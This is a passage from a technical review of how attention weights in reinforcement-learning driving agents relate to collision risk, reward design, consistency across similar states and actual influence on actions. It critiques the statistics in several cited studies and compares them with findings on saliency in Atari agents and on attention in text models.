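A rank correlation compares the order of two lists. It is +1 when they have the same order and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. In each episode, attention rises whenever risk rises, so both correlations are +1. In the pooled list, the three riskiest time steps have the three lowest attention masses. Every time step's two ranks differ by 3, so the squared differences add up to 54, and the pooled correlation is

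1 − (6 · 54) / (6 · 35) ≈ −0.54

The sign has flipped because the two episodes have different baselines. Throughout episode B, risk is higher but attention to other road users is lower, perhaps because there is only one other car. The extreme form of this effect is called Simpson's paradox.

Pooling scenarios can also exaggerate the link between attention and risk. If crowded roads have both more risk and more road users to attend to, the pooled correlation will be positive even if attention never responds to risk within any episode. The correlation doesn't separate whether an agent attends more to others when danger rises within an episode from whether it does so in scenarios that are more dangerous overall.

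The same problem arises in psychology when researchers measure each person several times. Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, warn that pooling such measurements can mislead, partly because measurements of the same person aren't independent and partly because the pattern within a person may differ from the pattern between people. They recommend estimating one slope for everyone and a separate baseline for each person. In the example above, this method would give a correlation of +1.

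Benabdelouahad and colleagues instead compute a separate correlation for each episode and then average them. They don't average the correlations directly, because the scale is compressed near its ends. They first convert each correlation ρ with Fisher's z-transform,

z = ½ · ln( (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ) )

then average the z values and convert the result back. The transform gives strong correlations more influence. For two episodes with correlations of 0.9 and 0.1, the plain average is 0.5, but the Fisher average is about 0.66.

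### Attention and collision risk

The within-episode correlation averaged +0.291 (95% interval +0.125 to +0.442), while the pooled correlation was only +0.088. Benabdelouahad and colleagues conclude that pooling seriously underestimates the link, by a factor of 3.3. This is right for their data, but the factor depends on how the baselines differ between episodes, so it can't be used to correct the results of other studies.

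A correlation also needs variation in both quantities. One scenario had 48 recorded dangerous events, more than any other, but risk stayed near its maximum throughout, so it varied too little to correlate with attention. The study therefore uses only scenarios in which the standard deviation of risk exceeds 0.2. Of the 50 scenarios, 31 passed this filter for the proximity agent and 28 for the route agent. The result applies only to episodes in which the danger varies, so it doesn't cover long calm drives.

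Attention seems to follow danger closely in about half of these episodes and to show no common tendency in the rest, rather than following it a little in most of them. The study counts 16 scenarios in which the proximity agent's correlation was strong, which it defines as above 0.5. If these are among the 31, the other 15 must average about zero or less for the overall average to be +0.291.

The time steps within an episode raise a further difficulty, because they are only a tenth of a second apart. Risk and attention both change smoothly, so each value is close to the one before, and 80 time steps contain much less information than 80 separate observations. A standard approximation for the effective number of observations is

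n · (1 − r₁r₂) / (1 + r₁r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of each series with its own previous value. If both are 0.95, an episode of 80 time steps is worth about four independent observations. Two smooth curves can easily show a strong correlation by chance over so short a stretch.

The clearest case is scenario s002, in which all three agents have strong correlations and the basic agent has the strongest, +0.990. The basic agent's episode ended early, after only 39 time steps, or about four seconds. Any two quantities that climb steadily over that time will have a correlation close to 1, so this figure is weak evidence about whether the basic agent monitors danger. The study marks all three correlations as significant at the 1% level, which would be justified only if the time steps were independent.

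The overall interval is more reliable because its width reflects how much whole episodes differ from one another, and episodes are a reasonable unit to count. It would have been about a quarter as wide if the calculation had treated the 80 time steps of each episode as independent. *EWAM* follows the same principle by averaging within each of 50 robot tasks first and then giving every task equal weight. It gets a confidence interval by redrawing whole tasks at random many times and measuring how much the average changes.

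The study's entropy comparison lacks this protection because it uses a Mann–Whitney test, which assumes independent observations. The test gives a p-value below 0.0001 for a slight rise in entropy, 0.033 bits, from calm to dangerous phases. The average within-episode correlation between risk and entropy, +0.199, is better evidence for the rise.

Benabdelouahad and colleagues also report that the attention mass on other road users rises by 77% in danger. They computed this figure only on episodes where attention and risk had a strong positive correlation, so a rise was almost certain. The average rise across all episodes would probably be much smaller.

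### Attention per token

Benabdelouahad and colleagues divide each category's share of attention by its share of the tokens, because the categories differ in size. A ratio of 1 means that the category gets as much attention as it would under an even split across tokens. The table shows the proximity agent's averages. Most of the figures come from the study, and the value for traffic lights is 100% minus the other four.

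| Category | Share of tokens | Share of attention | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints on the route | 3.6% | 16.4% | 4.6 |
| Controlled vehicle | 1.8% | 5.0% | 2.8 |
| Traffic lights | 8.9% | 20.9% | 2.3 |
| Points on the road | 71.4% | 52.1% | 0.73 |
| Other road users | 14.3% | 5.6% | 0.39 |

The road has the largest share of attention, but less than an even split would give it. Other road users get the least relative to an even split, with a ratio of about 0.39, even though the proximity agent's reward penalises closeness to them. On average, a token for another road user receives about half the weight of a token for a point on the road. In the dangerous phases of s002 it receives five to eight times as much, which the study takes as confirmation of "selective threat monitoring". Both figures can be true, but s002 is far from typical. Even in its calm phases, the proximity agent has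 14.4% of its attention on other road users, well over twice its overall average.

The low ratio may be partly due to empty tokens. The simulator reserves 40 tokens for eight neighbours and flags the ones that hold no valid data. In a scenario with three cars nearby, most of those 40 tokens are empty, so other road users actually take up less than 14.3% of the tokens.

The choice of unit matters even more. Each neighbour has five tokens, and each point on the road has one. Per token, a neighbour gets 0.14% of the attention and a road point gets 0.26%. Per object, a neighbour gets 0.70%, which is 2.7 times as much as a road point. The agent therefore seems to neglect other road users when attention is counted by token, but to favour them over the road when it is counted by object, and nothing in the network determines which count is right. A ratio is safer for comparing the same category between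 two agents or two moments, because the unit cancels out.

### The reward and the route

The largest difference between the agents is in their attention to the planned route, which the input represents as ten waypoints five metres apart.

| Agent | Route | Road points | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 7.1% | 63.2% | 29.7% |
| Route agent | 33.5% | 42.7% | 23.8% |
| Proximity agent | 16.4% | 52.1% | 31.5% |

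The route agent puts 4.7 times as much attention on the route as the basic agent, whose reward does not depend on the route. This is expected if agents learn to attend to whatever earns them reward. The basic agent still gives the waypoints twice the share they would get if attention were spread evenly, possibly because they also show where the road goes.

The figures for the basic agent are weak evidence, though, because they come from three scenarios and the agent crashed in two of them. In the tests by Charraut and colleagues, agents with a similar reward had a violation in only about 3% of episodes. Either these three scenarios were unusually hard or this agent drove badly, so its attention may not be typical of agents with its reward. In s002, where all three agents can be compared, the basic agent's mass on road points was 47.6%, against 41.9% for the proximity agent and 40.2% for the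 route agent. These gaps are much smaller than those in the table.

The comparison between the other two agents rests on far more data but is harder to interpret. Benabdelouahad and colleagues write that attention to the route follows the navigation content of the reward. But both of these agents earn rewards for navigation, and the proximity agent still gives the route only half as much attention. They attribute the drop to the proximity penalty, which they say redirects attention towards moving threats. The averages don't support this. Attention to the route falls by 17.1 percentage points between the two agents, while attention to other road users rises by only 1.4. Attention to road points rises by 9.4, and the remaining 6.3 go to traffic lights and the controlled vehicle. If the penalty caused the drop, it mostly moved attention from the route to the road.

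### Attention in calm phases

Benabdelouahad and colleagues consider a different result their most important. They compared the two agents in calm phases, when risk was below 0.2, and found that the proximity agent often had more attention on other road users even then. They call this a "vigilance prior" and argue that, because the penalty applies whenever another vehicle comes close, the agent learns that other road users always matter.

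Both agents had enough calm time steps for a comparison in 26 scenarios. The proximity agent had the higher attention mass in 16 of them, and in the other ten the gap was absent or reversed. If the penalty made no difference and each scenario were a coin toss, the proximity agent would have the higher mass in 16 or more about one time in six.

The study reports an average gap of 151%, but this average covers only the 16 scenarios in which the proximity agent had the higher attention mass. Leaving out the other ten guarantees a positive gap. Percentages also exaggerate differences between small numbers. In one scenario the attention masses were 0.042 and 0.006, which the study reports as a gap of 564%. In s002 they were 0.144 and 0.077, a gap of 86%, although the absolute difference is nearly twice as large. An average of the absolute differences over all 26 scenarios would have been more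 informative.

Benabdelouahad and colleagues point out that the two agents drive differently, so they don't meet the same risks. An agent that keeps its distance will spend its calm phases in different positions and among different vehicles than one that doesn't. A difference in attention may therefore come from the scenes rather than the networks.

The first time step is the only one where this objection doesn't apply. Both agents start after the same recorded second, so they should receive the same input, and any difference in their weights must come from the networks. In the scenarios that the study plots, the gap is already present at that step. This is the strongest evidence for a vigilance prior, although it comes from a few scenarios that the researchers chose as examples. Comparing the weights at the first time step of all 50 scenarios would need no new training or driving.

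### Reversed correlations

The proximity agent's attention followed risk closely in 16 scenarios, and in five of these the route agent's attention was negatively correlated with risk. Benabdelouahad and colleagues call these five cases the most valuable in the study because they suggest that the reward can reverse an agent's strategy, not only strengthen or weaken it. The researchers suppose that the route agent responds to danger by attending to the road to plan a way around it.

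They give figures for three of these scenarios:

| Scenario | Proximity agent | Route agent |
|---|---|---|
| s023 | +0.61 | −0.39 |
| s000 | +0.62 | −0.08 |
| s027 | +0.30 | −0.46 |

Only s023 is a clear reversal. In s000 the route agent's correlation is almost zero, and in s027 the proximity agent's correlation does not reach the study's threshold of 0.5.

The selection also makes reversals likely. The 16 scenarios are the ones in which the proximity agent had a strong positive correlation, and some of the route agent's correlations would be negative in any set of scenarios. The proximity agent must have negative correlations too. If the correlations in its 15 weaker scenarios average about zero, around half of them are probably negative, which is about a quarter of all 31. The route agent's rate is close to that, with five negative correlations among 16. The reversals could come from the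 reward or from ordinary variation between short, smooth episodes that the agents drive differently.

### One agent per reward

Benabdelouahad and colleagues trained all the agents from the same random seed, 42, and argue that only the reward can therefore explain the differences between them. The shared seed gives the networks the same initial weights, but once two agents earn different rewards, they drive differently, collect different experience and diverge in ways that depend a good deal on chance. Two agents with the same reward and different seeds might differ in their attention just as much. Testing this would require training several agents with different seeds on each reward and checking whether attention differs more between rewards than among agents with the same reward.

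Beylier and colleagues did this with the video game Pong, using saliency maps instead of attention weights. They trained 50 agents on each of two versions of the game, which look identical and include a second ball. The agent earns a reward for returning the second ball with its paddle in only one version. They computed every agent's saliency maps on the same set of game states, so differences in play could not affect the comparison. In each map, they added up the saliency of the pixels belonging to each object, much as the driving study adds up weights by category.

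The two groups hardly overlapped, scoring 0.97 on a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (complete separation). Agents that earned a reward for the second ball concentrated on it, and the others concentrated on the first. Beylier and colleagues then gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which they could reach only one of the two balls. The agents mostly went for the ball with the higher saliency, even after the researchers swapped the balls' colours. The saliency results held with three other methods of computing the maps.

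This is much better evidence that rewards shape what an agent relies on, but it comes from a simple game and doesn't concern attention layers. It also shows that rewards aren't the only influence. The agents that earned nothing for the second ball still gave it some saliency, and sometimes played it. In another experiment, Beylier and colleagues trained agents on four Atari games with four learning algorithms. All the agents in a game had the same reward, but their saliency still differed by algorithm, with separation scores between 0.80 and 0.93.

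Benabdelouahad and colleagues propose using attention as a check during development, though they don't claim that it explains the agents' decisions. If a reward is meant to make an agent careful around other vehicles, its attention to them should go up. The proximity agent's average attention to other road users is 5.6%, and the route agent's is 4.2%. Without more agents trained on the same two rewards, a developer can't tell whether this difference of 1.4 percentage points comes from the penalty or from chance variation between training runs.

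## Does attention stay the same when the traffic state is nearly the same?

Chance in training can lead two agents to attend to different things, but a single trained agent can also shift its attention between two nearly identical traffic states, such as when one car is half a metre further back. If the agent brakes in both states but its largest weight moves from one car to another, someone reading charts of the weights would see two different reasons for the same decision. Consistent weights would avoid this, but some small differences between states ought to change an agent's attention.

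### The consistency score

The consistency score of Fatehi and colleagues, the average cosine between the attention weights of similar states, can be written as

E_cons = average over pairs (s, s′) in S_ε of  α(s) · α(s′) / ( ‖α(s)‖ ‖α(s′)‖ )

Here α(s) is the list of attention weights in state s, and S_ε is the set of pairs of states that are less than a threshold ε apart. Fatehi and colleagues use the score in training their agents, but their paper gives no value for ε, no rule for measuring the distance between states, and no consistency score for the trained agents. The 89% they report for explainability is an overall figure.

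The cosine is a lenient measure. Suppose an agent has only two inputs and its weights go from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.6). The cosine is

(0.6 · 0.4 + 0.4 · 0.6) / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.48 / 0.52 ≈ 0.92

An operator who wanted to know the most important input would get opposite answers in the two states, even though the score of 0.92 seems close to perfect.

When there are many inputs, even unrelated attention weights can have a high cosine similarity. Suppose the weights in each of two states have a standard deviation of c times their mean, and the two patterns are unrelated. Their cosine similarity is then roughly 1 / (1 + c²), which is 0.8 when c is 0.5. A value of 0.8 for similar states therefore means little unless it is compared with the value for random pairs of states.

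Weights that never change get a perfect consistency score. Fatehi and colleagues combine consistency with a sparsity score, which is highest when one state dimension has all the weight. The sparsity score penalises a layer that always spreads its weight evenly, but a layer that put all its weight on the same queue in every state would get a perfect score on both.

The score is also an average, so it can hide rare failures. If 99 pairs have a cosine of 1 and one pair has a cosine of 0, the score is 0.99, even if that failure happened just before a crash.

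### Total variation and rank agreement

The distance between successive time steps, which is the share of the weight that moves, also works for two similar states. Statisticians call it the total variation distance. Rank agreement ignores the size of the weights and checks only whether the inputs stay in the same order. The measures give different pictures of the same changes:

| Change in the weights | Cosine | Total variation distance | Largest weight on the same input? |
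|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.6) | 0.92 | 0.20 | No |
| (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) | 0.999 | 0.02 | No |
| (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4) | 0.89 | 0.30 | Yes |

The total variation distance is easier to interpret than the cosine. Rank agreement detects the change in which weight is largest in the top row, but it penalizes the near-tie in the middle row just as much. It also becomes unreliable with long inputs. Among 280 tokens, most weights are tiny, and their order can change completely without a reader noticing any difference. Comparing only the few largest weights avoids this problem. For a driving agent, the total variation distance and the share of pairs in which the vehicle with the largest weight changed would together be more informative than an average cosine.

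### What counts as a similar state

The simplest definition is that two states are similar if their numbers are close. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, used this definition to measure how stable explanations are. Applied to attention weights, their measure is

L(s) = largest value of ‖α(s) − α(s′)‖ / ‖s − s′‖ over all states s′ within ε of s

The measure, L, is the largest ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input, rather than the average ratio. For data that can't vary smoothly, the search covers only the examples in a test set. The paper notes that no single value of L is right for every purpose, so it uses L to compare methods.

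How close two traffic states are numerically depends on the units. Leurent and Mercat's agent observes a car's heading as a cosine and a sine, and a turn of 10 degrees moves that pair of numbers by about 0.17. If positions are in metres and nobody rescales them, a car driving at 5 metres per second changes its position by the same amount in less than a twentieth of a second. The start of a turn would therefore add almost nothing to a distance computed from these raw numbers. Small differences can also matter in Fatehi and colleagues' mobile network, where urgent traffic meets its target with a delay of 0.99 milliseconds but misses it with a delay of 1.01 milliseconds.

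A stricter definition also includes the agent's action. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider changes too small to alter the prediction much, and *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) calls for similar explanations when two nearby points have similar labels. For agents with discrete states, Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, compute the connected region of neighbouring states in which the agent takes the same action, along with the smallest changes that would alter that action. Comparing attention between pairs of states within one such region would be a fair test of consistency.

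An agent can take the same action for different reasons. It may brake for a red light in one state and for a cyclist in another, and its attention should differ between them. Comparing the estimated reward of every action, not just the best one, would separate some of these cases. Two states could still have the same estimates by coincidence, so they should count as similar only if the numbers describing them are also close.

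Under a third possible definition, two states are similar if they are the same kind of situation, such as a left turn with one car approaching from the left. The cars may be in different places and the number of parked cars may differ, so the states can be far apart numerically. Someone has to label the situations and match each car to its role before comparing the weights. Because the weights sum to 1, any weight on extra cars leaves less for the others, so a car's weight may change even if the agent treats the situations alike.

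### When a change in attention is a fault

For two states that are close in their numbers, there are four possible combinations:

| | Same action | Different action |
|---|---|---|
| **Attention unchanged** | Expected, but constant weights would give the same result | A fault in the explanation if no heavily weighted input changed |
| **Attention changed** | A fault in the explanation if the estimated rewards also stayed the same | Correct if the difference between the states matters; otherwise probably a fault in the agent |

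The clearest fault is a large shift in attention while the action and all the estimated rewards stay the same. A reader would see two different explanations for effectively the same decision. If only the chosen action stays the same, the shift may be justified. For example, the intersection agent could choose "slower" in both states, but the estimated reward for "faster" could be almost as high in one state and far lower in the other.

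The weights are harder to judge as an explanation when they stay the same but the action changes. The agent may put a weight of 0.7 on an approaching car in both states but brake only in the state where the car is moving faster. The weight correctly identifies the car but leaves out its speed, so the explanation is incomplete rather than wrong. If none of the heavily weighted inputs has changed, an input with a small weight must have changed the action, and the weights are misleading.

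When attention and action change together, the weights may reflect a real change in the agent's computation, but that change may be a mistake. For example, if sensor noise in a distant car's position makes the agent switch from waiting to accelerating, the problem is the agent's behavior, and smoother weights would only hide it.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask whether an explanation should be stable when the model itself is not, and suggest that this depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone debugging a model may want to see everything that influenced the output, including noise, whereas someone trying to understand the task needs an explanation that focuses on the stable influences. Attention weights suit debugging better in this respect because they come straight from the network. If they change sharply between two nearly identical states, the instability is in the agent, not in a separate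 explanation method.

Separate explanation methods can be severely unstable. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for small changes to an image that would alter its saliency map as much as possible. In one case, the classifier predicted the same breed of dog before and after the change, with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but the two maps were very different.

### The car that turns away

Leurent and Mercat give an example in which a sudden change in attention is correct. Their agent has stopped at the intersection, and most of its attention is on an approaching car that could still go in several directions. The car's heading then changes slightly, which reveals that it is about to turn right, out of the agent's way. Attention to the car drops, and the agent immediately accelerates. They present this as evidence that attention can be "very sensitive to small variations in the traffic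 state".

The weights are shown only in two pictures, without numbers. As an illustration, if the weight on the approaching car fell from 0.9 to 0.2 and the weight on the agent's own car rose from 0.1 to 0.8, the total variation distance would be 0.70 and the cosine about 0.35. If the two states are within ε of each other, this would be a serious failure on the consistency score. The worst-case ratio L would penalize it even more, because it divides a large change in the weights by a small change in the state.

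The agent's response is still sensible, because driving on could have led to a collision before the car turned but was safe afterwards. An agent that kept all its attention on the car would be more consistent, but its chart would be less informative about why it started to drive. A good consistency score should therefore leave out pairs like this one, or at least count them separately. Fatehi and colleagues' definition averages over all similar states, including those that require different actions.

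The example compares only two moments, and the approaching car moved between them, so its heading wasn't the only thing that changed. A cleaner test would keep every position and speed fixed and change only the car's heading, a little at a time in both directions. Attention to the car should fall when the new heading takes it out of the agent's path and stay high when the car is still heading towards the agent.

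### What the feature gate guarantees

In a feature gate, the design of the layer limits how fast the weights can change. The gate computes α = softmax(W s + b), so when the state goes from s to s′, the scores change by W(s′ − s). Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that the output of softmax never changes by more than half as much as the scores. This holds for the ordinary length of a vector, for the sum of its absolute values, and for every other measure in the same family, the p-norms. It follows that

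‖α(s′) − α(s)‖ ≤ ½ · ‖W‖ · ‖s′ − s‖

where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector.

If lengths are sums of absolute values, ‖W‖ is the largest sum of absolute values in any column of W. Suppose this sum is 2 and one state dimension changes by 0.1. The absolute changes in the attention weights then add up to at most 0.1, so at most 5% of the attention can move. Anyone with the trained network can calculate this limit without running the agent.

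Nair also showed that the factor of one half can't be lowered. Most earlier work had used 1, and one paper had claimed ¼. How close a gate comes to the limit depends on how it divides its weight. When the score of dimension i changes slightly, the absolute changes in the weights add up to 2αᵢ(1 − αᵢ) times the change in the score. This factor is 0.5 when the dimension has half the weight and about 0.02 when it has 99%. A gate that puts nearly all its weight on one dimension is therefore very consistent, whether or not that dimension matters.

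The limit depends only on W, not on the later layers that turn the weighted state into an action. If W contains only zeros, the weights depend only on b and are the same in every state. The gate is then perfectly consistent, but the action can still depend on anything in the state, because the gate just multiplies each dimension by a fixed number. So a feature gate can be highly consistent without its weights being faithful.

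*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* proves a similar limit for SmoothGrad, a saliency method that averages a network's gradients over many noisy copies of the input. Adding more noise lowers the limit, so a researcher can make the explanations more stable without changing the model.

No such limit holds for all possible inputs when attention compares queries with keys. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that the output of standard self-attention can change arbitrarily fast, because the rate of change can grow with the spread of the tokens. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, notes that a limit exists when the inputs are bounded, but that it grows with the number of tokens and the size of the inputs. Positions and speeds in traffic are bounded, so some limit applies there, though it may be too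 loose to be useful.

For ego-attention, a narrower calculation is possible. If only one other car changes, the agent's query stays the same, and so do the scores of all the other vehicles. For the turning car's weight to fall from 0.9 to 0.2, its score must fall by

ln(0.9 / 0.1) − ln(0.2 / 0.8) ≈ 3.6

A small turn can cause such a drop only if the encoder and the key projection strongly amplify the car's heading. Training can lead them to do this where heading matters for the reward, but nothing in the design prevents them from amplifying noise too.

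### Changing the order of the vehicles

The state's representation can also change while the traffic stays the same. If the simulator swaps two cars in its list, the numbers that describe them move to different positions. Ego-attention applies the same encoder and projections to every vehicle, so each car keeps its score and weight. The output doesn't change either, because it is a sum over all vehicles.

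A feature gate lacks this protection because each row and column of W belongs to a fixed position in the list. For example, a gate might take the speeds of two cars, on a scale from 0 to 1, with b set to zero and a W that multiplies the first speed by 2 and the second by 1. If the fast car (0.9) comes first and the slow car (0.2) second, the scores are 1.8 and 0.2, and the fast car gets a weight of 0.83. If the cars swap places in the list, the scores are 0.4 and 0.9, and the fast car's weight falls to 0.62.

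This is a problem when a simulator lists vehicles by distance. Two cars at almost the same distance can swap places in the list after moving a few centimetres, and the weights on both may jump. A consistency score that uses the raw numbers to find similar states may miss these jumps, because the swap makes the two states look far apart and the score then excludes the pair. Giving each vehicle a permanent place in the list avoids the jumps, but the gate may still treat identical cars differently.

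### Agreement between retrained agents

An agent can have consistent attention weights across similar states even if a second agent, trained the same way with a different random seed, attends to different cars. For example, one might always attend to the car on the left and the other to the car ahead. To test whether the agents agree, researchers should give both the same fixed set of states.

Comparing attention between agents also requires matching their heads. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) compared language models that differed only in their random seed. Heads that attend to the previous token developed at similar times in training but appeared in different places in the network. In a driving agent with two heads, the head that attends to the left could be the first in one agent and the second in another. Comparing heads by number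 would then show strong disagreement between agents that attend to the same things. A feature gate doesn't need this matching, because each of its weights belongs to a named state dimension.

Networks that behave identically can still differ internally, and the most direct evidence comes from a simulated taxi. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 networks with different seeds to imitate the same optimal driver. Using a model checker, a program that works through every situation an agent can reach, they found that 82 of the networks behaved identically when the task was to complete five jobs. Yet a saliency method ranked the ten state dimensions differently in many of the 82. The paper lists 21 networks that share their exact ranking with at least one other, which suggests that the remaining 61 each had a unique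 ranking.

The disagreement is limited, since all 21 listed networks have the same dimension in first place and the same five dimensions in the top five, and differ mainly in the order of the rest. But Gross and colleagues found that the networks stopped behaving alike when the task became harder. Of five networks that always completed five jobs, one always completed seven, another did so 94% of the time, and two never did. Networks with identical behaviour in one task can therefore differ in ways that matter in another, so two conflicting explanations may both be faithful to their own network. The experiment doesn't show that the differences in ranking caused the failures.

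Driving models trained on labelled examples disagree more. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) trained two types of model to predict a car's actions from real traffic scenes and kept those that performed about equally well. They measured how closely the models' feature rankings agreed using Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. The average was 0.32 for 100 tree-based models and only 0.07 for 32 neural networks. When they counted only correct predictions, the averages rose to 0.40 and 0.14. The tree-based models agreed much better on which few features mattered most. As in the taxi experiment, these were saliency rankings, not attention weights.

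Studies of text models have compared attention weights themselves, with mixed results. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) found that the weights barely changed across eight training seeds on a set of film reviews, but were fairly arbitrary for one class of patients in a set of medical records. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) also found large differences between seeds, particularly in medical records, and reduced them by averaging a network's parameters during training. *SEAT* (2022) reports that ordinary attention weights were unstable when the seed changed and when the researchers replaced words with close synonyms. Agreement seems to depend heavily on the data, so these results cannot replace a test on driving agents.

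In reinforcement learning, the best evidence on retraining is again about saliency. The differences Beylier and colleagues found between learning algorithms in Atari games are relative, and agents trained with the same algorithm could still differ a good deal. In Breakout, one of these games, agents from three of the algorithms reached similar scores, but agents from two of them had about 20% of their saliency on the bricks, while those from the third had about 60%. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, only the agents that relied heavily on them did badly, which suggests that the difference in saliency was real.

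### How little has been measured on traffic agents

*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) lists both stability and faithfulness as criteria for a good explanation in reinforcement learning, and *XRL-Bench* (2024) measured the stability of seven explanation methods in four environments. Methods based on gradients were generally the most stable, and methods that perturb the input did poorly, much as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had found for classifiers. But the benchmark tested methods that explain a trained agent from outside, not attention weights.

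There is almost no data on whether attention weights in traffic agents stay the same across similar states. Fatehi and colleagues, Leurent and Mercat, and Benabdelouahad and colleagues do not report how much the weights change between similar states where the agent makes the same decision, or how closely retrained agents agree.

The first of these measurements would take little compute. A researcher could take states from recorded episodes, shift one vehicle slightly in each, and run the network again. Sorting the pairs by whether the estimated rewards also changed would separate justified changes in attention from unexplained ones, and pairs of unrelated states would provide a baseline. Measuring agreement between agents takes more training, but the agents from Leurent and Mercat's 120 training runs would be enough. Running them on the same set of intersections would show how often one head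 attends to the left and the other to the front and right.

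## Why might a large weight not mean a large influence?

Attention weights can be perfectly consistent and still be misleading, because a weight is only one of the numbers that determine how an input affects the agent's action. Some of the others can be worked out mathematically, and language model researchers have debated for years how much they matter in practice.

### From weight to output

An attention layer multiplies each input's weight by its value and sums the products, so an input with a large weight can contribute little if its value is small. Suppose two inputs have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and values of 0.1 and 2.0. The products are 0.08 and 0.40, so the input with the smaller weight contributes five times as much. *Order in the Court* (2021), which compares explanation methods for text models, mentions a correction by Kobayashi and colleagues that accounts for the size of each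 value vector. The correction ignores the vector's direction, but even a long vector has no effect if later layers don't respond to its direction.

A contribution to the sum is also different from causal influence, because softmax redistributes the weight of a deleted input. In ego-attention, deleting another vehicle leaves the remaining scores as they were, and a little algebra gives

output with vehicle i − output without it = αᵢ · (vᵢ − v̄)

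where v̄ is the weighted average of the remaining values. In the example, deleting the input with the weight of 0.8 moves the output from 0.48 to 2.0, while deleting the other moves it from 0.48 to 0.1. The input that contributed only 0.08 therefore has the larger influence, because its weight kept the other input's share small.

The formula also shows that a large weight can have no influence. If a car has a weight of 0.67 but its value equals the average of the others, deleting it changes nothing.

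### A tiny weight in a feature gate

In a feature gate, the scores do not stay fixed when one input changes, because the table W links every state dimension to every score. Differentiating s̃ᵢ = αᵢ · sᵢ shows how fast gated dimension i changes when state dimension k changes:

∂s̃ᵢ/∂s_k = αᵢ · [i = k] + sᵢ · αᵢ · (W_ik − W̄_k)

The bracket [i = k] is 1 if i and k are the same dimension and 0 otherwise. W_ik is the effect of dimension k on score i, and W̄_k is the average of that effect over all scores, weighted by α.

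The term with the bracket is the direct path, in which dimension k passes through the gate with its own weight. If α_k is close to zero, this path is nearly closed. The other term is the indirect path, in which dimension k changes the weights on other dimensions. For those dimensions, this term contains αᵢ rather than α_k, so it can be large even when α_k is tiny.

For example, a state might consist of the loads on two base stations, 0.8 and 0.5, and the speed of one vehicle, on a scale from 0 to 1. In this example, b is (0, 0, −5), and W is zero except for an entry of 2 that links the speed to the first station's score.

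| | Vehicle stopped (0) | Vehicle at full speed (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on load A, load B, speed | 0.498, 0.498, 0.003 | 0.880, 0.119, 0.001 |
| Gated values passed on | 0.40, 0.25, 0.00 | 0.70, 0.06, 0.00 |

The change in speed alone raised one gated load by three quarters and cut the other by the same fraction, even though the attention weight on speed stays below 0.5%. An operator would probably dismiss speed because its weight is so small.

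The frozen-weight gradients of Jain and Wallace would miss this too, because they keep only the direct path. Jain and Wallace defend freezing the weights as the natural choice because it measures the effect of changing a word while the attention on that word stays the same. In the gate above, the weight on speed and its frozen-weight gradient would both be small, even though speed matters. Changing the speed and letting the weights adjust would reveal its influence.

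### Mixing, bypasses and redundancy

A weight may also apply to something other than the input shown next to it on a chart. In a recurrent text model, the attention layer weighs hidden states, each of which can contain information from the whole text. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, point out that a weight therefore applies to a word in its context, and that training on classification does not favor keeping each word's information in that word's hidden state.

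This problem affects Fu and colleagues' car-following agent, whose attention layer weighs recurrent states. It doesn't affect the feature gate, which acts on the state directly, or Leurent and Mercat's agent, whose encoder handles each vehicle separately.

This agent's attention weights are hard to interpret as influence because the ego-vehicle also has a separate path around the attention layer, so the ego-vehicle's weight could be near zero while its speed decides the action. A change in its speed can also change the query, and therefore the weight on every other car.

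Redundant inputs, such as two cars that are each enough to make the agent brake, can also have large weights and no individual influence.

### The missing sign

Attention weights come from a softmax, which never produces negative numbers, so a weight can't show whether an input favours or opposes an action. For example, a car closing in from behind might raise the estimated reward for "faster" while a car stopped ahead lowers it, and both could have a weight of 0.4. If the agent then slows down, a reader who treats large weights as reasons for the action would wrongly count the car behind as a reason for slowing down.

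The sign of a vehicle's influence also depends on the action. The stopped car lowers the estimate for "faster" and may raise the one for "slower", so an agent with three actions needs three signed numbers per vehicle.

### "Attention is not Explanation"

The dispute over whether these problems matter in practice began with text models. Jain and Wallace trained recurrent networks with an attention layer to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. They ranked the words in each text by attention weight, by gradient and by how much the output changed when they deleted the word. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical orders, with 0 meaning no relation. The table gives averages for some of the data sets, with a range where the classes differed.

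| Task | Attention and gradients | Attention and deletion | Attention and gradients, no mixing between words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Online posts, baseball or hockey | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hospital records, diabetes or not | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

The last column comes from simpler networks that process each word separately before the attention layer. Agreement is much higher in these networks, which suggests that mixing information between words accounts for a large part of the problem.

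Jain and Wallace concede that gradients and deletion do not give the true importance of each word, and that a long text contains many irrelevant words whose importance ranking is mostly noise. But the same noise should also reduce the agreement between gradients and deletion, which was on average more than 0.2 higher than the agreement between attention and deletion.

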